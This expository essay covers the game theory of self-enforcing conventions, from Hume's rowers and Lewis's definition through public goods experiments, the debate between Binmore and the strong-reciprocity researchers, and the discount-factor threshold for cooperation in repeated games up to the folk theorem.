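# Designing self-enforcing conventions among self-interested parties

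## What a self-enforcing convention is

A self-enforcing convention is an arrangement that each party keeps, without outside compulsion, because keeping it is that party's best option as long as the others keep it too. Examples include driving on the left in Britain and using a common language or currency. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore extends the idea to the whole of a society's morality, law and government. He concludes that people who want better institutions should look for better conventions of this kind rather than rely on everyone becoming more altruistic. The subject therefore covers both why cooperation lasts and how to build it where no authority can force the parties to cooperate, as between sovereign states.

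### From Hume's rowers to Lewis's definition

The standard example of a self-enforcing convention comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Two men row a boat in time with each other, though neither has promised the other anything. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, explains why the arrangement lasts. If one man rows harder than the other, the boat goes in a circle, so each wants to match his partner's stroke. Once the strokes match, neither has a reason to change. Many rhythms would work, and the one the men settle on is an accident of their history. Hume thought that property, language and money arose in much the same way, slowly, as people learned that breaking the pattern caused them trouble and came to rely on each other to keep it.

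Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave the idea its modern form in 1960. He saw a convention as a social device that coordinates people on one stable outcome when several are possible. In his best-known experiment, he asked people where and when two friends should go if they had agreed to meet in New York the next day but hadn't set a place or time. The usual answer was Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and it works because each person expects the other to think of it.

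The philosopher David Lewis defined this formally in *Convention* (1969). He considers a population P whose members repeatedly face the same kind of situation S, and a regularity R in how they act in it. R is a convention if and only if, in every instance of S, each member follows R, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. The reason for this preference must be that S is a coordination problem and that general conformity to R is a "coordination equilibrium", an outcome in which no one would have been better off if any one person, themselves included, had acted differently. Lewis also requires all of this to be common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

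Binmore rejects Lewis's requirement of common knowledge. Something becomes common knowledge only through a public event, one that cannot happen without everybody knowing it has happened. Two people can achieve this by catching each other's eye, but it almost never happens in a population of millions. It is therefore hard to see how driving on the right could have become a convention on Lewis's definition. Small groups do not seem to need common knowledge either. When one friend texts to suggest meeting for coffee and the other texts back "OK", they usually meet, although the second friend never learns that the reply arrived.

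A well-known model by Ariel Rubinstein appeared to support Lewis. In his Email Game (1989), one player learns of an opportunity that benefits the players only if both act. Their machines automatically confirm each message, including each confirmation, until one is lost. Rubinstein showed that if the players keep to their default action when no message has been sent, they must keep to it however many messages get through. But this result depends on the automatic confirmations. When Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players choose whether to confirm, they found equilibria with full cooperation, including one that needs only a proposal and an "OK". The parties to a convention need good reason to expect each other to comply, but they can have it without each knowing that the other knows, and so on without end.

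### Games, payoffs and best replies

In game theory, a game is any situation in which people or animals interact. A player's plan of action is a strategy, and a payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the player's goals. A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others.

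*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) uses four games between two players, Adam and Eve, who each have two possible actions. In the table, Adam's payoff comes first in each pair, and bold type marks the Nash equilibria.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first | Adam first, Eve second | Adam second, Eve first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (dove, hawk) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **1, 1** |
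| Stag Hunt (dove, hawk) | **4, 4** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |
| Driving Game (left, right) | **1, 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Battle of the Sexes (boxing, ballet) | **2, 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 2** |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses dove (cooperate) or hawk (defect). If Eve plays dove, Adam gets 2 from dove and 3 from hawk. If she plays hawk, he gets 0 from dove and 1 from hawk. Hawk is his best reply either way, and the same is true for Eve, so both play hawk and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both played dove. A generation of scholars thought this game captured the essence of human cooperation problems. Binmore thinks they were plainly wrong, because the game is as unfavorable to cooperation as possible, and a species whose whole social life had this form would never have become social.

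The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which two hunters agree to take a stag together, but either may leave to chase a hare. Here dove is the best reply to dove, and hawk to hawk, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-enforcing once they exist. Cooperating is still a gamble. If p is the chance that Eve plays dove, Adam expects 4p from dove and 3p + 2(1 − p) from hawk, so dove is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Lewis's definition is too narrow to count a habit of mutual defection as a convention. When both players are stuck at hawk, Adam would gain if Eve alone changed her action (he would get 3 instead of 2), so the outcome is not a coordination equilibrium. Yet it is just as self-enforcing as mutual cooperation. A reformer needs a word that covers both, so "convention" here means any shared understanding that leads people to coordinate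 on one equilibrium where several exist.

In the Driving Game, the players do not care which side they drive on so long as they choose the same one. In the Battle of the Sexes, a honeymoon couple who have lost each other in New York must each decide where to spend the evening. Both would rather be together than apart, but Adam prefers the boxing and Eve the ballet. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, but neither is better for both players. The problem of settling on one of several equilibria is called equilibrium selection.

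There are two reasons to look for lasting arrangements among Nash equilibria. If rational players could work out the solution of a game, it would have to be an equilibrium, because otherwise someone would have reason to depart from it. Players who don't reason about the game but adjust by trial and error towards whatever gives them a better result, as Hume's rowers do, can also settle only at an equilibrium.

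### What "self-interested" means

Payoffs need not be money, and a player who maximises them need not be selfish. Economists infer payoffs from choices. If Adam's payoff is 3 when he plays hawk against dove and 2 when he plays dove against dove, this means only that he would choose hawk if he knew that Eve had chosen dove. Anyone who chooses consistently behaves as though maximising the average value of something, which economists call utility. It may be profit or the welfare of one's grandchildren. Binmore assumes only that players pursue their goals consistently, whatever those goals are. If Adam came to care enough about Eve, his payoffs would change, and the two would no longer be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

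An assumption this thin predicts nothing until someone specifies people's goals, and Binmore is less neutral when he specifies them. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, reads him as holding that people act mostly selfishly but give some help to those who help them, in line with prevailing norms of fairness. Widerquist adds that even after returning to the book several times, he could not tell how much fairness is supposed to affect what people do. A designer can accept the formal definition while doubting this picture of human nature.

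### The social contract as an equilibrium

Binmore calls the whole repeated interaction among a society's members its game of life. The rules of that game are constraints that nobody can break. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński says they are set by things such as technology and the laws of physics and biology, and excludes purely social rules, which bind only where something enforces them. A society coordinates on one equilibrium of its game of life through a set of common understandings that nobody signs and most people could not describe. Binmore calls this set a social contract.

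A self-enforcing convention must be an equilibrium because citizens have their own goals, which sometimes conflict. If following the common understandings is not Adam's best reply, he gains by departing from them, and no outside agency stops him. Others in his position do the same. Binmore states in *Natural Justice* that when a society's arrangement requires people to act against their interests, it becomes unstable, and sooner or later another replaces it.

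An experiment by Binmore and colleagues at the University of Michigan gives the argument some support. Pairs of subjects each demanded a sum of money, and both got what they demanded if the demands were compatible and nothing otherwise. In ten opening trials, robots trained each group towards one of four outcomes. Two of these were not quite equilibria, though a player could gain less than a dime by deviating from them. The subjects then played thirty trials against random members of their own group. Binmore reports that every group began by playing as the robots had trained it and ended at an exact equilibrium. The near-equilibria therefore did not last, even though players had so little to gain by deviating. Different groups reached different equilibria, and subjects tended to call their own group's outcome the fair one. However, the experimenters had fixed the payoffs and the subjects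 had little to think about except money, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the claim about whole societies.

Binmore argues that statutes, courts and police are part of the game of life, not outside enforcers of it. Laws are conventions written down with unusual care rather than rules of the game, since people can break them. Judges and police officers are players with their own goals, who enforce the law only while it suits them. Binmore worries less about officials who take bribes than about bureaucracies that slowly come to serve their own staff instead of the public.

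Whether an enforcer counts as external therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the game. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) describes a legal contract that commits Adam and Eve to play dove because a court will punish a breach. That description is fair for two traders in a working state, but not for the state as a whole, since the court's own conduct then needs explaining. Nor does it fit a group of parties with no court above them.

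### Planning cooperation

Reform is possible because a society usually has many equilibria and may be in a poor one. Repeated interaction increases the number of equilibria, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. Sweden moved from one equilibrium to another in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No driver had to make a sacrifice, because once each expected the others to switch, switching was the best response.

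Binmore calls deliberate reform of this kind "planned decentralization", the title of the last chapter of *Natural Justice* (2005). Someone plans the arrangement, and the people living under it then run it themselves, each for their own reasons. Economists call the planning "mechanism design", which means choosing the terms of an interaction so that players who pursue their own goals bring about the result the designer wants. Widerquist thinks this is the best part of the book. He summarizes the advice as saying that a planner should never count on people to act against their own interest, and should arrange the rewards so that the outcome is stable, efficient and fair when everyone acts in their own interest.

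Binmore wants reformers to work out which social contracts are feasible before they ask which is best. That requires a hard-headed assessment of the present contract and of what it could become, given the levers of power within reach. This leads him to the harsh conclusion that nobody would have gained anything by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle held that barbarians were natural slaves. The example is also a reason to be cautious about the method, because judgements of feasibility can be wrong, and argument is one of the levers that change what people will accept.

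Critics have questioned both what the planner may change and what the planner should aim for. Rasmusen (1995), in *Review of Game Theory and the Social Contract*, complained that the first volume of Binmore's earlier treatise analysed the equilibria of the existing game but stopped short of changing its rules. He pointed out that a player can benefit from a new rule that lowers his own payoff if he misbehaves. Rasmusen's position is closer to Binmore's than it seems, because although nobody can rewrite the rules of the game of life, people can set up an inspectorate or deposit a bond. Either step changes everyone's best replies, provided that the inspectors and the holder of the bond have their own reasons to do their jobs. Widerquist finds Binmore vague about which reforms he wants, and Ślepowroński objects that he urges a wider use of fairness without saying what that would involve in practice.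 These are fair complaints about his politics, but they don't affect the rule that feasibility comes first.

How much is feasible depends on whether people can bind themselves, and Binmore disagrees with the philosopher David Gauthier about whether they can. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that rational agents should become "constrained maximizers", who keep a fair bargain even when they would gain by breaking it. If duty were no more than interest, he says, morals would be superfluous. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, grants that people could design better societies if they could make unbreakable commitments, and that they would often want to. But he denies that a commitment can exist with nothing to enforce it. Announcing a commitment does not create one, and appealing to a "natural law" that obliges people to keep their bargains only raises the question of what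 enforces that law. He concludes that rational agents can agree only on equilibria, though he calls this conclusion unpalatable. The argument does not prove that people lack an inner capacity to bind themselves, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone whose plan depends on one.

The designer of a self-enforcing convention has five questions to settle. The first is which motives to count on, because the payoffs depend on them. The second is whether, given those payoffs, each party would keep its side if the others kept theirs. Often a party would do so only because cheating has consequences, so the third is whether the other parties can notice a breach and have their own reasons to penalise it. Several arrangements may pass these tests and still favour different parties, as in the Battle of the Sexes, so the fourth is how to divide the gains in a way that all of them will accept. The fifth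 is how to get the parties from where they are now to the new equilibrium when each of them, like a hunter in the Stag Hunt, would lose by moving alone.

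## Whether goodwill or a shared benefit can carry cooperation

The designer's first question is which motives to count on. Two common answers are that everybody will contribute because everybody gains from cooperation, and that people care about each other enough to contribute even when they would gain by holding back. If either were true, self-enforcement would be unnecessary. Economists study both with a game about a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it.

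### Why a shared benefit is not enough

Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. For every token in the pot, each of the four receives 0.4 of a token, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes g tokens ends with 20 − g + 0.4G, where G is the total in the pot. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

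All four players prefer 32 to 20, but none of them can choose between those outcomes, because each controls only their own contribution. The table shows a player's final holding, depending on how many of the other three contribute all their tokens.

| The player's choice | No others contribute | One other contributes | Two others contribute | Three others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
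| Keep 20 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens is better by 12 in every column. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so contributing all 20 loses 12. The group gets 1.6 from each token, but 1.2 of that goes to the other players. If one player free rides while the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 44 and the contributors get 24 each instead of 32. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, so the game is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

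Telling the players how much they could all gain does not change this. A player who expects the others to contribute can get 44 by keeping everything, and a player who expects the others to keep their tokens would get 8 instead of 20 by contributing alone. A larger benefit helps only if it raises the contributor's own share above the cost. If each token returned 1.1 to every player, each would do best by contributing, whatever the others did. For example, a shipping company that accounts for most of the traffic past a dangerous rock may pay for a lighthouse by itself and put up with the free riders. This is less likely in larger groups, because each member's share tends to shrink. If a hundred people split the 1.6 that each token produces, the contributor gets back 0.016.

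Nearly everyone wants the services that taxes pay for, yet Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, predicts that if the authorities stopped auditing returns, there would soon be too little money to fund those services. He cites an American survey in which the share of people who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes rose from 11 to 17 percent in five years. The tax commissioner attributed the rise to people who comply seeing others cheat and, over time, coming to feel like chumps.

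### How much the players would have to care

Players may also value tokens that go to others. Suppose a player values each of these tokens as much as *a* tokens of her own. Contributing one token leaves her 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the others 1.2 tokens in total, so she contributes if 1.2*a* is greater than 0.6, that is, if *a* is greater than one half.

That is a high figure. Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict how much an animal will sacrifice for its relatives, gives full siblings a weight of one half and nephews and nieces a quarter. A player who cared about the other three exactly as much as the rule predicts for siblings would be indifferent between contributing and keeping her tokens. Players who cared more would be playing a different game, as Adam would be if he cared enough about Eve, so a designer who assumes such players has not solved the original problem.

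Binmore sides with Thomas Hobbes, who held that rational self-interest could largely explain human cooperation, against Joseph Butler, who tried to rebut Hobbes in 1726. But Binmore does not claim that people care only about themselves. Almost everyone in an ancestral band of hunter-gatherers was a relative, so it does not surprise him that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. Some will occasionally make a large one, but only "a tiny fraction of saints", he says, will do so regularly. He thinks this fits everyday experience and the results of dictator games, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another.

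His opponents, a group of behavioural economists, accept most of that description but disagree with him about how large the departures from self-interest are and whether they last once people have some experience.

### How contributions change with experience

Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of all subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. He expects Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour well when the problem is simple and clearly presented, enough money is at stake, and subjects have time to learn by trial and error, but he does not expect it to describe beginners. Andreozzi (2022) calls him extremely sceptical that human rationality can explain social interactions, and Binmore's confidence in equilibrium does come from what people learn, much more than from what they work out in advance.

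The generosity fades with repetition. Two 1995 surveys, by John Ledyard and David Sally, covered the many public goods experiments run by then. According to Binmore, both found that 90 percent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. He attributes the initial generosity to habits from daily life, where people mostly cooperate with others who will meet them again and can penalise a cheat. The laboratory game is similar enough to trigger the same response, but after several rounds subjects notice that it has no such penalties.

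The anthropologist Jean Ensminger saw something like this among the Orma of East Africa, who contributed generously in her version of the game. Her research assistants recognised it at once as "the harambee game". *Harambee* is the Swahili word for village collections that pay for things such as a school, and villagers strictly enforce contributions. Ensminger suggested that the Orma trusted each other in the experiment because they associated it with an institution in which free riders suffer consequences. She also reported that national and regional *harambee* collections, which lack that local enforcement, were corrupt. The Orma seem to have played her game only once, so nobody knows whether their contributions would have fallen with repeated play too.

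Contributions may also decline because people who are still willing to cooperate refuse to do so alone. Suppose three of the four players each give all 20 tokens in the first round, and afterwards each matches the average that the other three players gave in the previous round. The fourth never gives anything. The three each give 13.3 tokens in the second round and 8.9 in the third, and their contributions keep falling by a third every round, to about half a token each by the tenth. One free rider has brought contributions close to zero, although the other three never learned to prefer free riding.

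A fall in average cooperation could mean that people are learning that they benefit from free riding, or that most people are retaliating against a few free riders. In the first case, the designer has to change that incentive for everyone. In the second, penalties that reach the few free riders may be enough to keep the rest cooperating.

### What happened when players could punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on this point in 2000. In an ordinary public goods game, nearly all their subjects were contributing nothing after ten rounds. They then added a stage after each round in which a player could pay a small amount to impose a much larger loss on a chosen free rider. Contributions rose, and after about ten rounds subjects had learned to cooperate.

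Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, shows how the extra stage changes the incentives in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version set out earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the cheated player can then give up 1 to reduce the defector's payoff by 3, leaving the defector with 0 and the punisher with −1. If players expect this punishment, cheating a cooperator brings 0 and cooperating brings 2, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But punishing leaves the cheated player 1 worse off than doing nothing, so the threat works only if people will carry it out at a loss.

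Fehr and Gächter's subjects did pay to punish free riders, both when the same people stayed together for a fixed number of rounds and when the groups changed after every round. In the changing groups, a punisher could not expect to benefit later from the free rider's better behaviour. Pure self-interest does not easily explain why anyone paid.

Binmore answers that a very small departure from self-interest would be enough. He cites a model by Jakub Steiner in which players feel slightly angry with free riders and punish only the worst one. They share the cost, so each pays very little. The punishment still deters everyone, because anyone who free rides alone is the worst free rider. On this account, the experimental result does not require strongly altruistic subjects, but some motive beyond money was still at work, and a small amount of it changed the result completely.

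### Strong reciprocity

The American economist Herbert Gintis (2006) draws a bolder conclusion from these experiments in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*. He argues that evolution has given people emotions that lead them to reciprocate and to identify with their own group, and that this is incompatible with Binmore's picture of self-regarding individuals. He calls the disposition strong reciprocity. Strong reciprocators cooperate with cooperators and punish those who do not cooperate, even when they expect to end up worse off for it. Weak reciprocators return favours and injuries only when doing so serves their own interests over time.

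The argument for strong reciprocity begins with the limits of weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate out of self-interest. Weak reciprocity requires that people expect to deal with each other for a long time, that the group is small enough to watch, and that news of who cheated travels quickly and accurately. But people in large societies deal with strangers all the time. Strong reciprocity could support cooperation where these conditions fail, because strong reciprocators will punish people they will never meet again. Punishing one person also does less damage than the usual response in repeated games, which is to stop cooperating and so hurt innocent members of the group too.

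Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Guala summarises experiments in North America and Western Europe in which proposers offered 30 to 40 percent on average, an equal split was the most common offer, and responders rejected offers of 30 percent or less about half the time. In other experiments, people who had only watched someone behave unfairly paid to punish the offender.

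Supporters of strong reciprocity also reject Binmore's claim that subjects are applying habits from repeated games by mistake. They point out that subjects behave differently when they know a game will be played only once, so they evidently understand the difference. Guala, who criticises strong reciprocity elsewhere, agrees with them here. Generous play in the ultimatum game persists through several rounds. He says that critics who ask whether it would survive hundreds more are not making a testable prediction unless they bring new evidence.

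The theory also does not require natural selection to favour people who lose by being good. In *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) argue that people take pleasure in acting ethically and feel pain when they do not, and that ethical behaviour was fitness-enhancing in the human past. Computer models offer some support, since strong reciprocity can spread in them if groups differ from each other, members of a group resemble one another, and more cooperative groups survive more often. In the same models, however, people who enjoy enforcing rules can keep a bad rule in place as easily as a good one, which is a risk for anyone designing a convention.

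If Gintis is right, the traditional advice on institutions needs revising. Hume recommended designing constitutions as if every man were a knave who pursued only his private interest. Gintis and his collaborator Samuel Bowles concluded from the punishment experiments that designers should instead give public-spirited people opportunities to punish free riders.

Binmore replies that these results come from a narrow selection of games. In the ultimatum game, any split of the money can be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the responder will reject anything below 40 percent, offering 40 percent is the proposer's best reply, and accepting it is the responder's. Subjects who bring a fairness norm into the laboratory therefore have little reason to abandon it. He also objects that nobody has found a formula for people's concern for others that works across games. The best-known attempt, by Fehr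 and Klaus Schmidt, assumes that people dislike unequal outcomes. In Binmore's experiments on a two-stage ultimatum game, no formula based only on how much money each player received fitted the data.

He argues persuasively that a designer cannot predict how fair the parties will be in one setting by measuring their fairness in another. His account of the ultimatum game is less decisive. Although it explains why a norm of fair offers lasts, it does not show that the people who reject unfair offers are indifferent to fairness.

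### What a little goodwill can do

The philosopher and economist Don Ross defends Binmore on different grounds. In *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* (2006), he argues that Gintis overlooks both the normative requirements of Binmore's theory and the time scale on which it models human evolution. A theory of lasting institutions can leave out behaviour that is real but short-lived, and motives that are too weak or irregular to build on. Ross also objects that Gintis's account would need strong reciprocity to evolve in a sudden jump. Binmore thinks Gintis could meet this objection by having strong reciprocity develop from weak reciprocity.

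Paul Seabright, an economist at Toulouse, accepts part of this defence in *The evolution of fairness norms* (2006). He agrees that people's departures from self-interest are usually small, but denies that they are haphazard, since people fairly predictably return generosity and punish what they consider unfair. He also argues that small departures can have large effects. If a few people really do reciprocate, others gain by imitating them, because a reputation for trustworthiness attracts partners.

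Binmore's reply to his critics contains a model in which a minority of reciprocators can sustain cooperation among self-interested people. Eight employers and nine workers meet anonymously for a fixed number of periods. An employer who offers a low wage gets 0.1. One who offers a high wage gets 0.9 if the worker makes an effort and nothing if the worker shirks. One person in eight is a "reciprocating robot" who offers high wages and works hard until somebody breaks the pattern, and the rest are self-interested. In the final period every self-interested worker shirks, but a high wage still brings the employer 0.9 with probability one eighth. That averages 0.1125, slightly more than the 0.1 from a low wage. Working backwards, Binmore finds an equilibrium in which even the self-interested workers make an effort until the last period.

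He offers the model to explain an experiment in which workers rewarded generous employers with extra effort, which Fehr and colleagues interpreted as lasting reciprocity. Binmore points out that in 16 of the 26 final rounds where a worker could have returned the favour, the worker made the least possible effort. Many of the workers therefore seem to have been protecting their reputations. But the model still depends on the one eighth who are real reciprocators, because without them employers would offer low wages throughout. The two men agree more here than their language suggests, since both believe that a small minority with the right motives can support cooperation by a self-interested majority.

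Binmore and Ross still disagree with Seabright about how to read Hume. Binmore and Ross take his advice to mean that institutions should work even if everyone is a knave. Seabright thinks it could mean that institutions should survive the arrival of some knaves in a population where most people are not knaves. He argues that police forces and courts pass only the second test. A corrupt policeman has to worry that he will come before an honest judge. If every officer and every judge acted only for private gain, the system would collapse unless society developed far more intrusive surveillance than it has now.

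Seabright's reading is the more realistic account of how existing institutions work, but a designer who relies on it has to know roughly how many knaves there are and whether the arrangement itself will attract or create more. Binmore's reading is safer when the designer doesn't know this.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Experiments may exaggerate how far people will punish each other in ordinary life. Guala accepts the narrow reading of these experiments, that they measure people's attitudes to unfairness. The wide reading is that they reproduce the mechanism that supports cooperation in real communities. He finds no good evidence for this, even in the small societies without central authority that its supporters often cite.

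Guala's most useful figures come from a study by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner of the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari. She recorded 171 episodes of punishment, most of them purely verbal. She judged that 8 percent had bad consequences for the punishers, even counting broken friendships and the departure of a group member. Only 2 percent involved physical confrontation, and none of those caused serious injury. None of the episodes that went badly for the punishers concerned a failure to share or to do one's part. Guala calculates that punishers lost almost nothing material.

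Small societies do deal with free riders, but generally as a group and with little loss to the punishers. Guala retells a case Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of central Africa, who hunt by driving animals into a long line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. On the way home the other hunters criticised and mocked him. At a meeting that evening, one of them quietly suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important to hunt on equal terms. Cephu's few families could not hunt effectively alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat. The group ate it, and one of them later took some food to his family. Cephu lost a great deal of standing, though punishing him took almost nothing from the other hunters.

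People who punish others individually risk retaliation, which most experiments rule out. When experimenters allow it, subjects avenge about a quarter of the sanctions they receive. The gain in cooperation from punishment disappears, and total earnings are among the lowest in any public goods experiment. Villages that managed shared pastures in the Italian Alps avoided this by writing charters that restricted membership and appointed guards, who kept a third of the fines they imposed. Historians have found similar institutions elsewhere. These institutions generally reduce the burden of punishing a breach, so they don't depend on anyone's willingness to bear it.

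Barclay (2012) replies to Guala's article in *Proximate and ultimate causes of punishment and strong reciprocity*, accusing him of confusing the psychological mechanism that triggers a behaviour with that mechanism's evolutionary function. Someone may punish out of anger without any thought of gain, even if anger evolved because it was beneficial in the long run. Evidence that punishment eventually benefits the punisher would therefore not show that people punish to gain that benefit. Barclay also warns against rejecting the wide reading too quickly. Another reply, *Gossip as an effective and low cost form of punishment*, describes experiments in which participants spent their own earnings to pass on information about people who had behaved selfishly. It also cites research in which people behaved better when they knew an observer was likely to gossip about them.

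The gossip experiments confirm that people feel a strong urge to act against free riders, as Gintis says, and identify a form of action easy enough to be common, as Guala's account requires. In his reply to critics, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) accepts that the motives exist but maintains that nobody has shown them to be effective outside the laboratory. Researchers have not rigorously measured the losses and gains from punishment in the field, so costly punishment may still support cooperation in some places. But a designer who relies on it is relying on something that researchers have mostly seen in laboratories.

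Guala's criticism applies only to punishment. He thinks the evidence that people return cooperation with cooperation, the other part of strong reciprocity, is much better and includes field experiments. People may find it easier to pass up a chance to exploit someone than to take a loss to punish someone.

### When a designer can use goodwill

Goodwill works best when contributing requires only a small sacrifice. In the four-player game, a contributor had to value other people's tokens at more than half the value of her own. Suppose contributors also receive public credit worth half a token to them for each token they give. The loss per token then falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and anyone who values the others' tokens at more than one twelfth the value of her own will contribute. Many more people will meet that standard. Some goodwill is still needed, because contributing remains unprofitable even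 with the credit.

Goodwill can sustain cooperation only if behaviour is also visible. People cannot reciprocate conduct they don't know about, or use gossip to punish a breach that nobody has noticed. The arrangement should be able to survive on self-interest where parties can cheat unseen, where a single breach would bring a very large gain, where members come and go too quickly to acquire reputations, or where an organisation's representatives are generous but may not be in their posts next year.

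Adding penalties to an arrangement that already runs on goodwill may weaken cooperation. Seabright cites evidence that higher penalties for tax evasion have sometimes reduced compliance, apparently because honest taxpayers took the change as a sign that many others were cheating and so paid less. Penalties can still be useful, since people also stop complying when they see cheats go unpunished. A designer therefore has reason to include penalties in the agreement from the start, before anyone can read them as an accusation.

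Cooperation that relies on goodwill usually starts well and fails gradually. In the example with one free rider, the three willing players were still giving almost 9 of their 20 tokens in the third round, which might have looked like a modest success. High early contributions are weak evidence that an arrangement will last. Good behaviour that continues only while a reputation is useful can be just as misleading, because it may stop when the parties expect their dealings to end. Those who gave generously at first are the most informative people to watch. If they start giving less and complain that others are not doing their share, there may still be few enough free riders for a penalty to bring the rest back.

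## Testing whether each party would keep its side

When goodwill isn't enough to sustain an arrangement, each party needs a self-interested reason to keep its side. A single Prisoner's Dilemma provides no such reason, but a repeated one can, because a party that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. A designer can calculate whether that loss outweighs the gain from cheating for each party. The calculation below assumes that the parties see every breach as soon as it happens.

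### Comparing a breach with the future it gives up

Let T be Adam's payoff in a round when he breaches and Eve cooperates, R when both cooperate, and P when both breach. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he gives the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It combines his patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 90 percent chance that the arrangement will still be running, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

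Suppose Eve plays dove until Adam plays hawk, and then plays hawk for ever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. If Adam keeps his side, he gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If he breaches now, he gets T once. Eve then plays hawk in every later round, his best reply is hawk too, and he gets P each time:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping his side is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R. So Adam keeps his side when

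δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what he gains from one breach. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount he loses in each round afterwards. Breaching later would be no better for him, because he faces the same choice in every round. Eve's threat is also credible, because once both players expect each other to play hawk for ever, hawk is each player's best reply.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use the same threshold to sort the results of laboratory experiments. They note that the grim strategy is the strongest possible punishment for defection in this game. No milder response will therefore keep a party below the threshold cooperating every round.

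In Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, T is 3, R is 2 and P is 1, so the threshold discount factor is 1/2. If Adam breaches, he gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. At a discount factor of exactly 1/2, keeping his side and breaching are both worth 4 to him, since a breach brings 3 now and a discounted total of 1 from all later rounds.

The length of a round matters as much as the payoffs. A party that gives next year half the weight of this year is exactly at the threshold of 1/2 if the other side can respond to a breach only once a year. If the other side can respond within a month, the payoffs for a round shrink in proportion, so the threshold stays at 1/2. But the discount factor per round rises to about 0.94, and the party passes the test easily.

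### When one breach can be decisive

If the prize for a single breach rises from 3 to 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 8/9. The table shows how the threshold rises with the prize. The last column gives the average number of rounds the parties must expect to play if they are perfectly patient and discount the future only because play might stop.

| Prize for one breach (T) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Expected number of rounds |
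|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4/5 | 5 |
| 10 | 8/9 | 9 |
| 101 | 99/100 | 100 |

The firm with a discount factor of 0.855 would keep its side if the prize were 6 and break it if the prize were 10. (With a prize of 10, the players could do better still by taking turns to exploit each other, for an average of 5 each. But the player who goes first would then have to be trusted to let the other have a turn.)

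If the victim can still retaliate, a high enough discount factor below 1 will deter a breach, however large the prize. But in some contests a single breach can settle the outcome. Suppose that Adam's breach leaves Eve too weak to hold him down, so he gets D in every later round instead of P. The condition becomes R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δD. Since T is greater than R, this fails at every discount factor if D is at least as large as R. Greater patience doesn't help, because a patient Adam also puts more weight on the later rounds in which he gets D. For such a contest the designer has to change the payoffs, either by making a decisive lead harder to win or by ensuring that the other side can respond before the lead becomes decisive.

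### The folk theorem

The threshold for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of the folk theorem, which got its name because several game theorists worked it out independently in the early 1950s and none could claim it. Under the theorem, players who are patient enough and can monitor each other can sustain any feasible outcome of a repeated game that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible.

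The proof starts with a chosen outcome and a plan for what each player must do in each round to produce it. The players also threaten that if one of them departs from the plan, the others will hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on. Anyone who gets more than that under the plan, and who cares enough about the future, does better to comply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because the worst Eve can do to Adam is play hawk, and his best reply is also to play hawk. Mutual cooperation, which gives each an average of 2, can therefore be sustained. In the Battle of the Sexes, the couple can go to the boxing on odd days and the ballet on even days, and average 1.5 each.

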